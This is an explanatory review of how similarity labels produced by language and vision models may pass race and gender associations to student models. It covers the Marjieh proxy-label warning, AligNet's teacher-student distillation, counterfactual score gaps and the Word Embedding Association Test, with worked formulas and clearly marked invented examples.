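# Do similarity labels from language models carry race and gender bias into training?

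## Similarity labels and what counts as bias in them

A similarity label is a number or ranking for how alike two items are. Engineers use these labels to train machine-learning models or to choose between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, two photographs of chairs might get 0.9, while a chair and a cucumber might get 0.1. For decades these labels came from people, who rated words, pictures or sounds in psychology experiments. Language models, and models that handle both images and text, now produce many of them. A label produced by a model is a proxy similarity label, because it replaces a direct human judgment. The model that produces the label is the labelling model, and the model that learns from it is the student model.

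Labelling models can pick up race and gender bias because they learn from human writing. If that writing mostly calls nurses "she", a labelling model may rate a sentence about a nurse as closer to one about a woman than to one about a man, and a student model trained on those ratings may learn the same difference. In *Words Are All You Need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) proposed a way of making proxies for human similarity judgments and warned that these proxies could amplify race and gender gaps.

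### How people and models judge similarity

The simplest method is pair rating, in which each participant rates how similar two items are on a numerical scale and researchers average the ratings from several participants. Marjieh and colleagues used about five ratings for each of the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 sound recordings. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs. Raters also use scales differently, which *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives as the reason many researchers ask for choices instead of numbers.

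In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (the example in *VICE* (2022)), and decides which two are most alike, leaving the third as the odd one out. Participants don't have to agree on what the numbers on a rating scale mean. The largest collection, THINGS, holds 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Those objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them. Because people disagree with one another, the best accuracy any model could reach in predicting these choices is about 67%, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), compared with 33% for guessing.

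Part of the disagreement comes from the question itself, because two things can be alike in one respect and unlike in another. *C-STS* (2023), a paper on rating sentences, writes a person's overall rating as a weighted sum:

similarity = w₁ · sim₁ + w₂ · sim₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1.

Each sim is the likeness in one aspect, and each weight is the importance the rater implicitly gives that aspect. In "A man is cooking" and "A woman is cooking", the action matches fully (1) and the gender does not match at all (0). A rater who puts nine tenths of the weight on the action scores the pair 0.9, and one who splits the weight evenly scores it 0.5. Neither rater has made a mistake. Much of the argument about gender in similarity scores is about how much weight to give gender.

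A model usually gets its score from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. For example, the lists (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8. Training gives similar directions to words that appear in similar contexts, so the angle between two words can indicate how similar their meanings are. Words also pick up gender associations from these contexts. In *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021), a score based on each occupation's cosine similarity to words such as "she" and "he" correlated strongly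 with the percentage of women in that occupation.

### What training does with the score

Many tasks depend on measuring how similar two things are. A search engine ranks documents by their similarity to a query, and a recruitment tool matches résumés to job descriptions. Contrastive learning trains a model on pairs that belong together and pairs that do not. Each training step moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of non-matching pairs further apart. OpenAI trained CLIP, its widely used image-text model, this way on images and their captions.

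A learned similarity score can be used in four ways to build another model. One is as a *target*, the number the new model is trained to reproduce. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) in which the small model matches the large model's pairwise similarities instead of the labels that came with the data. The small model is therefore trained to reproduce any slant in those similarities.

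Used as a *metric*, the score compares the outputs of finished models with a reference text and changes no parameters. Engineers keep the model that scores best, so their choice depends on which differences the metric misses as well as which it captures. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes two pieces of career advice from a test for gender bias. One recommended a master's degree in computer science and the other a degree in engineering management. BERTScore, a metric that compares texts through their embeddings, gave them a similarity of 0.95, although the test was meant to detect this difference between technical training and preparation for leadership.

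A *reward* is a score that training is designed to raise. The student produces an output, the labelling model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because training reinforces whatever raises the score, even a small bias in the scoring can influence what the student learns. A *filter* uses the score to select the student's training data. For example, engineers might discard every image whose caption scores below a threshold. Bias would then show up in the pass rate, the share of each group's data that the filter keeps. Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, found that CLIP models trained on data from sophisticated filters tended to contain more social bias. They compared existing models, so filtering may not be the cause.

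### From text to use

Bias in human writing has to pass through several steps to reach a finished product. The text shapes the labelling model, which produces labels. The labels enter a loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, and the loss shapes the student model that people eventually use. Some systems use a reward or a filter instead of a loss. Each step needs its own evidence, much of which comes from counterfactual pairs, two inputs that differ only in a word, name or pronoun that signals a social group.

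| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Text to labelling model | The association appears in the trained model, and in more than one training run |
| Labelling model to label | Counterfactual pairs get different scores, with a consistent direction |
| Label to loss | The affected items occur in the training data, and the loss depends on the part of the score that differs |
| Loss to student model | Two students that differ only in their labels, original or corrected, differ in bias |
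| Student model to use | Errors or outcomes differ between groups in the finished system |

Similarity models trained on the same text can differ in how strongly they associate professions with gender. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, devised a test that compares a sentence such as "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking" and with "A woman is walking". They did this for many professions and checked whether the difference between the two scores followed the share of women in each profession. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applied the test to 100 similarity models. These came from five copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times, with only the random seed varying. The correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so an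 audit of one labelling model reveals little about another trained the same way.

The direction of the changes matters because a model can be sensitive to gender without favouring men or women. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested language models that sort emergency patients by urgency. Changing only the gender word flipped 19.2% of Gemini-3-Flash's decisions, but the flips favoured neither men nor women. This sensitivity is a different fault in a medical tool from bias against women.

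*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) shows that a student can inherit a teacher's persistent error even with abundant data. That error is statistical and unrelated to social groups, but the result means we can't assume that enough examples would remove a bias. Correcting the teacher doesn't guarantee an unbiased student either. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on four datasets and found that students often relied more on misleading correlations than their teachers did.

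Researchers have argued longest about whether bias inside a model predicts unequal treatment when the model is used. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) raised and lowered the bias in word embeddings, then built applications with them, including hate-speech detectors and programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable correlation between bias in the embeddings and unequal treatment by the applications. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model to guess people's occupations from online biographies. However much bias they removed from the model beforehand, it still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". The biographies used for fine-tuning explained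 far more of this gap than the original model did.

Some evidence points the other way. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that earlier comparisons had compared different kinds of bias. When they matched the words in both measurements, they found moderate to high correlations in some settings and almost none in others. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, used a single measure throughout. They found that a model's gender bias before prompting correlated at 0.94 or more with its bias when it was prompted to do a task. This is good reason to expect that a biased model will give biased ratings when asked to rate pairs. But they claim only a correlation, and because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, their finding does not show whether a student model trained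 on those ratings will also be biased. A biased labelling model is therefore a reason to test the student.

### Three senses of "bias"

Some of the disagreement is about what "bias" means. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 gave no working definition of the term. For similarity labels, three senses of "bias" need separate names.

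A *stereotyped association* is a pattern in the labelling model's embeddings, such as words for men lying closer to words about careers and words for women lying closer to words about family. The standard association test measures it with cosine similarities.

A *score gap* is the difference between the scores of the two members of a counterfactual pair. It counts as bias when the task gives no reason for it. This idea follows *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), which defines a model f as counterfactually fair if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every counterfactual version x′, where ε is a small tolerance. The paper describes a toxicity detector that failed this test, rating "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

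A *downstream gap* is a difference between social groups in the finished system's errors or outcomes, like the one between male and female surgeons. It can arise even when the text contains no words that identify a group. *The Resume Paradox* (2023) used embedding similarity to match the job descriptions in people's résumés to official descriptions of occupations. In computing and mathematical jobs, the correct title ranked higher on average for men than for women. Men and women in the same occupation describe their work in different words, and swapping pronouns would not reveal that difference.

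An invented example shows how the senses of bias differ. Suppose the reference sentence is "A nurse promised to phone the pharmacy", and the counterfactual pair is "The nurse said he would call the pharmacy" and "The nurse said she would call the pharmacy". The reference doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so both sentences match it equally well. If the "she" sentence scores 0.91 and the "he" sentence 0.86, the gap of 0.05 is bias in the second sense. A stereotyped association probably explains it. Any downstream gap depends on how the labels are used. A hospital search tool trained on them might miss more notes about male nurses, or the difference in scores might be too small to change any ranking.

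Scores should differ when gender is part of the meaning. If the reference is "All the patients in the trial were women", then "The trial enrolled only female patients" should score much higher than "The trial enrolled only male patients". A labelling model that scored them equally would be wrong, and a doctor looking for evidence about women would get studies of men. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals, and give the example of "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight". Most existing tests don't account for this problem. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 took identical treatment of groups as the ideal, even though groups sometimes differ in relevant ways. One of its examples is the American military draft, which applies to men and not to women. *Do LLMs Really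 Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) also warns that forcing identical treatment can produce serious factual errors.

### When the stereotype is statistically true

In the walking-nurse test, the four main models that Webster and colleagues examined gave score differences that correlated at 0.56 to 0.64 with women's share of each profession. One could defend these scores on the grounds that most nurses in the United States are women, so a walking nurse is probably a woman and "A woman is walking" is more likely to describe the same scene. That reasoning would be sound if the label meant "the probability that both sentences describe one event".

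A similarity label is meant to measure how close two sentences are in meaning. "A nurse is walking" does not state the nurse's gender, and employment figures do not change what the sentence means. Webster and colleagues object to predictions that rest mainly on previously learned correlations when the input itself contains the evidence. In the pharmacy example, the input refers to the nurse as "he", so the proportion of women among other nurses is irrelevant. A label of 0.91 also does not show how much of the score reflects meaning and how much reflects the American labour market, and a student model trained on it will apply the American pattern even in a country where most nurses are men.

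Accuracy does not depend on the statistic either. The 100 models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* all agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), and the more accurate ones were only slightly more gendered. When Webster and colleagues trained a model on text with the gender words swapped, the average correlation with women's share of the job fell from 0.56 to 0.06, while accuracy stayed at 0.89. The same training did not reduce unequal recognition in their test on real biographies, where the measure went from 0.29 to 0.32.

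### Describing usage or correcting it

The opposing view is that a similarity score should reflect usage as it is. Its defenders can point to an older, neutral meaning of "bias" as slant or prior knowledge, which Ghosh and Wilson trace through the literature. If human raters place "nurse" closer to "woman", a proxy that keeps the two apart reproduces their ratings less accurately. Choosing which associations to remove is also a value judgment. And some associations are useful to keep. Wang and colleagues remark that linking women with shopping may seem harmful, but a model has to know the link to recognise the stereotype. Similarly, a historian studying attitudes in old newspapers would want embeddings with such associations intact.

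The weak point of this view is its reliance on usage "as it is", because usage can depart from the facts. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) observes that people may picture a typical chief executive as a man even where labour statistics show no male majority. Usage also differs between raters, who each apply their own weights, so somebody still has to choose whose usage counts.

Sivakumar and colleagues invoke the opposite position, "We're All Equal", which treats any skew between groups as a structural bias that needs correcting, even when it reflects real employment. Applying that rule to every pair would erase the difference between a trial on women and a trial on men.

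Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which concern the world as it is, from normative tests, which concern the world as it should be. Correlation tests don't specify which of the two is intended, and neither does a bare request to rate the similarity of two sentences. A score meant to record usage should keep the association between nurses and women, but a label for what two sentences state should count gender only where it is part of the meaning being compared. The dataset behind *C-STS* applies this by naming the aspect to compare for each pair. But when Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had people relabel its validation set in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, they found discrepancies on 55% of the items, partly because the named aspects were ill-defined.

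## Replacing human similarity ratings: the 2023 warning and AligNet

Engineers use proxy similarity labels mainly because ratings from people cost too much. Marjieh and colleagues presented a cheaper method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. They asked people to describe single items instead of comparing pairs, then used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were.

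### From descriptions to similarity scores

About ten people write a short caption for each item. In the video experiment, the instructions were to describe all the important activities, leave out unimportant details and use at least five words. A language model turns each caption into an embedding, and the researchers average the embeddings for each item. The label for a pair of items is the cosine similarity between their averages. For example, the captions "slicing an onion" and "chopping carrots" have no words in common, but their words occur in similar contexts, so the model gives them similar embeddings and the label for the two clips is high.

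The saving from using captions grows with the size of the dataset. Rating every pair of N items five times takes 5 · N(N − 1)/2 judgments, while writing ten captions for each item takes 10N captions, so there are (N − 1)/4 times as many ratings as captions. For 1,000 clips, that means about 2.5 million ratings or 10,000 captions, a ratio of about 250. For 100 clips, the ratio is about 25.

Writing a caption takes longer than giving a rating, so the saving in working time is smaller. Captioning one video took participants a median of 291 seconds in total, or about 80 hours for 1,000 videos. Even at five seconds per rating, 2.5 million ratings would take almost 3,500 hours.

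Marjieh and colleagues also collected tags, which are descriptions of a word or two, from chains of participants. One participant tags a clip, and the next gives each tag one to five stars, flags any that are wrong and adds any that are missing. Most chains ran for at least ten rounds. The researchers turned the tags into embeddings using ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of word embeddings built from a database of commonsense facts and from older word embeddings. For the videos, similarity scores based on the final tags had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for tags from the first round.

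### How well the proxies matched people

To test these proxies, Marjieh and colleagues compared them with 611 pre-trained models that used no text: 569 for images, 36 for audio and 6 for video. They checked both groups against human ratings of 31,320 pairs. The pairs came from five sets: photographs of animals, of furniture and of vegetables, recordings of actors speaking with different emotions, and short videos of human activities. The image ratings already existed. For the rest of the data, the researchers ran nine experiments with 1,492 participants in the United States, and they released a total of 206,339 human judgments.

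Proxies based on people's descriptions generally beat the models that worked directly from pixels or sound. On the videos, the best video model reached a correlation of 0.65, against 0.74 for the tags. For images, audio and video alike, the best method joined the embeddings of the best language model to those of the five best models for that medium. No method agreed with the human ratings as closely as the raters agreed with one another.

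Two variants used models for more of the work. In one, captioning software instead of people described the images, and the correlation fell to 0.29. In the other, the researchers gave the language model GPT-3 people's tags for two images, along with three examples of rated pairs, and it completed the text with a number between 0 and 1. It rated a chimpanzee and a zebra 0.14, for example. These ratings correlated with human ones at 0.62 on average, although the examples drew on human ratings of only 12 pairs.

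An average like this can hide large differences between kinds of pairs. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that similarity ratings from GPT vision models matched human ratings better for pairs of images from the same category than for pairs from different categories. A proxy that matches human ratings well overall may therefore match them poorly on the comparisons a particular student model depends on.

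### What the warning rests on

Among the limitations in their paper's conclusion, Marjieh and colleagues write that their proxies can support machine-learning datasets but are "at risk of baking in high-level human biases", with "amplifying race and gender gaps" as one possible result. They urge researchers to take great care over what goes into a training objective.

The researchers report no experiment to support this warning. Neither the paper nor its supplement compares scores across race or gender, and the researchers did not train a student model on their labels. The warning is a reasonable prediction about how other people might use the method, but the paper does not show whether the effect would occur or how large it would be.

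Three of the five sets contain only animals, furniture and vegetables, so they could not have shown race or gender bias. The speech recordings and activity videos do involve people. They would suit a test of score gaps because participants judged how similar the emotions or activities were, which gives a clear reason to ignore who is speaking or moving. It would be hard to justify a proxy rating two angry recordings as less alike because one speaker was a man and the other a woman. The published results give only correlations over whole sets of pairs, which don't show whether such gaps occurred.

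Those correlations would barely register a gap of this kind. Suppose a proxy copies the human ratings exactly, except that it scores a pair 0.05 lower whenever the two speakers differ in gender, which happens in half the pairs. Suppose too that the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and do not depend on gender. The gap adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the correlation with human ratings is

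0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.025²) ≈ 0.992.

A consistent gender gap would lower a perfect score by less than 0.01, far less than the distance between the methods in the ranking.

Correlation with human ratings can also favour a biased proxy. If the raters had marked mixed-gender pairs down by 0.05, a proxy that reproduced that gap would have a correlation of 1, while one that judged only the emotions would have a correlation of 0.992. Ranking proxies this way measures how closely they match the raters and doesn't test whether the raters were fair.

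### Where bias could enter the method

The warning mentions only human biases, but some of the bias in these labels could come from the language model. Human bias and model bias need different corrections.

Caption writers decide which features of an item to mention. In the video task, they had to judge for themselves whether a person's gender was an important detail. They might write "a person repairing a car" when the mechanic is a man and "a woman repairing a car" when the mechanic is a woman. A language model could then reasonably score the two captions as slightly different, although the activity is the same. Removing gender stereotypes from the model would not fix this, because the difference is already in the captions. The researchers would have to edit the captions or change the instructions.

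Participants who tagged recordings earned one cent each time another participant kept one of their tags, and a tag disappeared if more than two people flagged it. These rules remove mistakes and probably most insults, but they also reward participants for writing what other American participants will accept. If most of them described a woman's raised voice as "hysterical" and a man's as "angry", both tags would survive, and the proxy would treat the same emotion as two different ones. One advantage of tags is that someone can read them before any model uses them, and each recording had only about nine.

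The embeddings can add associations that no participant wrote down. The tag "nursing", for example, might bring a clip closer to one tagged "woman". The size of this effect for tags depends partly on whether the makers of ConceptNet Numberbatch had already debiased the version used. Marjieh and colleagues do not give a version number or mention debiasing, so this is unclear. Debiased word embeddings would have protected only the tags, because the captions went through separate language models, including BERT and versions of RoBERTa.

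Some versions of the method also fit the embeddings to human ratings, which creates another way in. An earlier paper by the same group, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022), *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, gave every dimension of an embedding its own weight:

similarity = w₁a₁b₁ + w₂a₂b₂ + …,

where a and b are the embeddings of two images. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced human ratings, then tested them on images that they had held back. For Numberbatch, the share of the variation in human ratings that the scores explained rose from 35% without weights to 63% with them.

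This kind of fitting sets how much a feature counts only if that feature varies among the rated items. Ratings of chairs and tables don't show how much gender should count when two people appear in a picture. A dimension that separates wood from metal might also separate men from women in other images, and its weight would apply there too. In the 2023 paper, the researchers left this kind of fitting out of their main analysis because its results were unstable. AligNet depends on a similar step.

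### AligNet's teacher and its labels

AligNet is both a dataset of machine-made similarity labels for photographs and the method that produced it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues published it in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, November 2025). The team, led from Google DeepMind, wanted to correct vision models' common tendency to group images by surface features. In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat mostly choose the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

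The human choices in the THINGS collection cover only one photograph of each object. When the researchers fine-tuned vision models directly on these choices, the models overfitted and lost earlier skills. So the researchers fitted one large model to the human choices and used it to label many more photographs. This labelling model, the teacher, started as SigLIP-So400m, a Google model trained on images paired with text.

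The researchers left SigLIP itself unchanged and added a small adapter. It turns each image embedding x into Wx + b, where W is a table of learned weights and b is a list of learned numbers. For three images i, j and k, the teacher then calculates a similarity S for each pair and converts the three similarities into probabilities:

p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

This is the probability that i and j are the most alike, which makes k the odd one out. For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The adapter learns to match estimates of how people's choices would divide among the three options. A penalty keeps it from disturbing the finer distinctions SigLIP already learned.

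SigLIP agreed with 44.24% of human choices before this step and 61.7% with the adapter. The second figure is not far below 66.67%, the highest agreement possible given how often people disagree with each other.

The teacher then labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. The researchers sorted the photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's embeddings and built 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, they kept the teacher's probabilities for all three possible answers, known as a soft label, rather than only the most likely answer.

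Each student model calculates its own three probabilities, q, from its own embeddings. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = average over triplets of Σ p log(p/q),

where the sum runs over the three pairs in a triplet. The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher's label is 67%, 24% and 9% and the student gives each pair a third, the loss is about 0.27. Training then raises the student's similarity for the first pair and lowers it for the other two. A second term keeps the student's parameters close to their starting values.

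The teacher supplies all the labels in this loss, so the student learns from the teacher's errors as well as its correct labels. The term that keeps the student near its starting point might weaken the effect of those errors, but it would also help preserve any bias the student already had.

### Students of aligned and unaligned teachers

Training on AligNet made every student agree with people more often. An image classifier called ViT-B matched 34.9% of the THINGS choices before the training, little better than guessing, and 60.5% afterwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested four models on ten datasets, giving them a single example of each category to learn from, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. On a set of photographs that vision models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

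These gains could have come from learning from any large teacher, whatever similarities that teacher encoded. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure using SigLIP without the adapter as the teacher. The paper's preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), gives the full results. The table shows agreement with the human choices in THINGS for five students that are built alike but were pretrained differently.

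| Student and its earlier training | Before | After unaligned teacher | After aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, classifying images | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| CapPa, writing captions | 40.6% | 47.0% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B, matching images with text | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| DINOv1, images without labels | 46.8% | 47.9% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2, images without labels | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
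| *The teacher itself* | – | *44.2%* | *61.7%* |

The students began 16 points apart. After training, they were within about 3 points of one another, at a level that depended on their teacher. DINOv2 initially agreed with people more often than the unaligned teacher did, and learning from that teacher slightly reduced its agreement. This drop makes sense if the student was adopting the teacher's similarity judgments, but a general benefit from extra training would not explain it.

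Changing the teacher altered some of the triplets as well as the labels, because the researchers chose triplets by clustering the teacher's embeddings. Despite this confound, the difference between the two groups is large and regular enough to leave little doubt that students learn a teacher's similarity structure.

In a second experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two student copies of ViT-B, one trained by each teacher, and found the 200 pairs of photographs on which they disagreed most. Both photographs in each pair came from the same category. Forty-nine people then rated how similar the pairs were in content. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the aligned teacher's student and at −0.12 with those from the other student, which seemed to separate images by features such as colour and style. The contrast would be smaller for ordinary pairs, since the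 researchers had picked the most extreme disagreements and told participants to ignore superficial features.

An engineer who measured only accuracy could easily have missed this difference. On tests with a single example per category, the aligned teacher's students did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, but the margins were small. Most of the improvement over the original models came from the large teacher and the training method, which both groups shared. Two students can therefore be almost equally accurate and still differ in which things they treat as similar. Two students that differ in how they treat men and women could also be almost equally accurate.

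None of this shows that AligNet passes on social bias, because nobody measured any. The researchers did not compare images that differed only in a person's gender or race, or look for differences in errors between groups. The students learned a broad arrangement of objects, with animals in one region and furniture in another. The triplets were designed to teach that arrangement, and almost all of them reinforced it. A gender stereotype would affect only the photographs that show people, so the students would get far fewer examples of it and might learn it more weakly or not at all.

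A direct test of whether distillation passes on social bias would need two teachers that differed in a known social association and labelled the same photographs of people. The students would have to start as identical copies of one model, because most vision models already have social associations. Research on sentence encoders has come closer to such a test.

### The human judgments that a proxy imitates

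In their discussion, Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that "human judgement is full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies". They add that ideas of similarity may vary between individuals and cultures, and that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable in a technical system. They suggest future work on learning from human knowledge without copying human imperfections. Unlike the 2023 warning, this passage does not mention race or gender.

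Raters can reasonably differ in how much weight they give gender. Some people shown a male nurse, a female nurse and a male surgeon would pick the surgeon as the odd one out because of his job, and others would pick the female nurse because of her gender. Grouping by gender becomes a problem when a student model learns it as a general rule and, for example, sorts photographs of hospital staff by gender when a user searches by profession.

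A proxy can also amplify a human tendency. Suppose 60% of people group the three photographs by gender and 40% by job. If each label records only the most common answer, a student model trained on those labels would group by gender every time. AligNet's soft labels reduce this risk, because a teacher model that had learned the split correctly would pass on the 60% and 40%.

Even so, models trained this way can agree with the majority more often than an individual person does. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people in a dataset called Levels. On triplets of very different things, an individual participant agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time, while the AligNet students agreed with the majority 65.7% to 68.6% of the time. That consistency is an advantage when comparing things like lizards and lemons, but if the majority shared a prejudice,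 the models would probably follow it more reliably than an individual participant would.

The THINGS choices probably contain little information about gender. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that people choose the third object as the odd one out, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. If two of the objects were a male and a female nurse, people would choose almost any third object, such as a toaster, as the odd one out. Gender could change their choice only when the third picture also showed a person. If 20 of the 1,852 did, gender could change the average by about one percentage point at most. Any strong social association in AligNet's teacher is therefore more likely to come from the images and text on which Google first trained SigLIP than from the human choices the adapter learned to imitate.

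## Stereotypes in embedding similarity: words, names and résumés

Word embeddings are the simplest example of how a model picks up social associations from text, because an algorithm builds them only from which words appear near one another. Larger embedding models show related patterns, and some companies now use such models to match people with jobs.

### From neighbouring words to cosines

People can often guess what an unfamiliar word means from the words around it. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) gives the example of someone who boils water in a "balak" to make tea. A balak is probably something like a kettle, because "boil", "water" and "tea" also appear around "kettle". An embedding algorithm applies the same idea to billions of sentences, giving words with similar neighbours similar lists of numbers. In the embeddings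 that Bailey and colleagues used, "scientist" has a cosine similarity of 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead".

Gender associations arise in the same way. Suppose we count how often three words appear near "ward", "she" and "he" in a small, invented collection of text:

| | Near "ward" | Near "she" | Near "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 6 | 1 |
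| man | 1 | 1 | 6 |

If we treat each row as an embedding, the cosines are

cos(nurse, woman) = (6·1 + 4·6 + 1·1) / (√53 · √38) ≈ 0.69,

cos(nurse, man) = (6·1 + 4·1 + 1·6) / (√53 · √38) ≈ 0.36.

"Nurse" and "woman" get similar embeddings even if they never appear in the same sentence, because both often appear near "she". If "nurse" had appeared equally often near "she" and "he", its cosine similarities to "woman" and "man" would be equal. Real algorithms use a far larger vocabulary and compress the patterns of which words appear near each other into a few hundred numbers per word.

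### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test measures whether one set of words lies closer to male words, relative to female words, than another set does. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y (such as career words and family words), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (such as male and female words). The association of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

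A positive value means that w lies closer to the male words. The effect size compares the two target lists:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all target words.

Take four words, "career", "family", "he" and "she", with these invented cosines:

| | he | she | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| career | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| family | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

"Career" leans towards "he" and "family" towards "she", with a difference of 0.30 between them. An effect size needs more than one word per list. With only one, the standard deviation depends on the same two numbers as the difference, so d is 1.41 whatever the cosines are. Adding "salary" (s = 0.02) to the career list and "home" (s = 0.00) to the family list gives a difference of 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.13 and d = 1.25.

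A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) explains the test and applies the method to emoji with different skin tones. The computer regroups the target words in other ways and recalculates the difference each time. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways. The real split gives the largest difference, but a result this strong would occur by chance one time in six, so a convincing test needs longer lists.

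With lists of equal length, d can't exceed 2. It doesn't measure the absolute size of the gap, since d would stay the same if every value of s were ten times smaller. The effect size can therefore be large even when the differences are too small to change a similarity label noticeably.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the test in *Science* in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. In the embeddings they studied, men's names lay closer to career words and women's names to family words, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) recount in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. Using American employment figures, Caliskan and her colleagues also found that words for jobs with more women lay closer to female words. The machine translation research described earlier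 found a similar pattern. No one had labelled the training text by gender, so the algorithm must have learned these associations from how people used the words.

### "Person" and "man"

Bailey and colleagues looked for a more basic association, between people in general and men. Philosophers and linguists have long argued that people treat men as the default human beings and women as a special case. If so, words for people in general should share contexts with words for men more often than with words for women.

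The researchers used embeddings trained on a May 2017 web crawl of over 630 billion English words from 2.96 billion pages. They compared 30 words for people ("someone", "humanity") with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were on average closer to the words for men than to the words for women, by 0.017 in cosine similarity. The effect size was 0.47, which is medium by the usual conventions. Earlier research found an effect size of 1.24 for the association of science with men and the arts with women.

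One possible explanation is that "man" and "he" can refer to people of either sex. Bailey and colleagues removed such words from the list and got similar results. They also repeated the comparison with words for people's traits. A set of 538 traits lay closer to words for men (effect size 0.29), as did a separate set of 178 traits from psychological research on stereotypes (0.19).

The researchers found that, among these traits, words for men were about as close to those stereotyped as feminine, such as "compassionate", as to those stereotyped as masculine, such as "brave", while words for women were closer to the feminine ones. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, with p-values of 0.039 and 0.049 in the two sets.

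For similarity labels, the gap of 0.017 matters more than the effect size. It could change the order of two nearly equal scores, but it would hardly affect a filter that removes only very poor matches. The figure comes from single words with one fixed embedding each. A sentence encoder, which produces one embedding for a whole sentence, might treat "A person is cooking" differently.

### Sentences and newer models

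Newer language models compute a new embedding for a word in each sentence, so "plumber" could have a more female embedding in "She is a plumber" than in "He is a plumber". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this in *Is She Even Relevant?* with a Dutch version of BERT that they trained from scratch. They found the boundary that best separated the embeddings of female words from those of male words, then checked which side occupations fell on in short sentences. Stereotypically male jobs often stayed on the male side even when the sentence began with "she". Job titles that Dutch speakers use for both sexes also defaulted to male. The study tested only one model, on very short sentences, but it shows that a clear pronoun does not always correct an association learned from other text.

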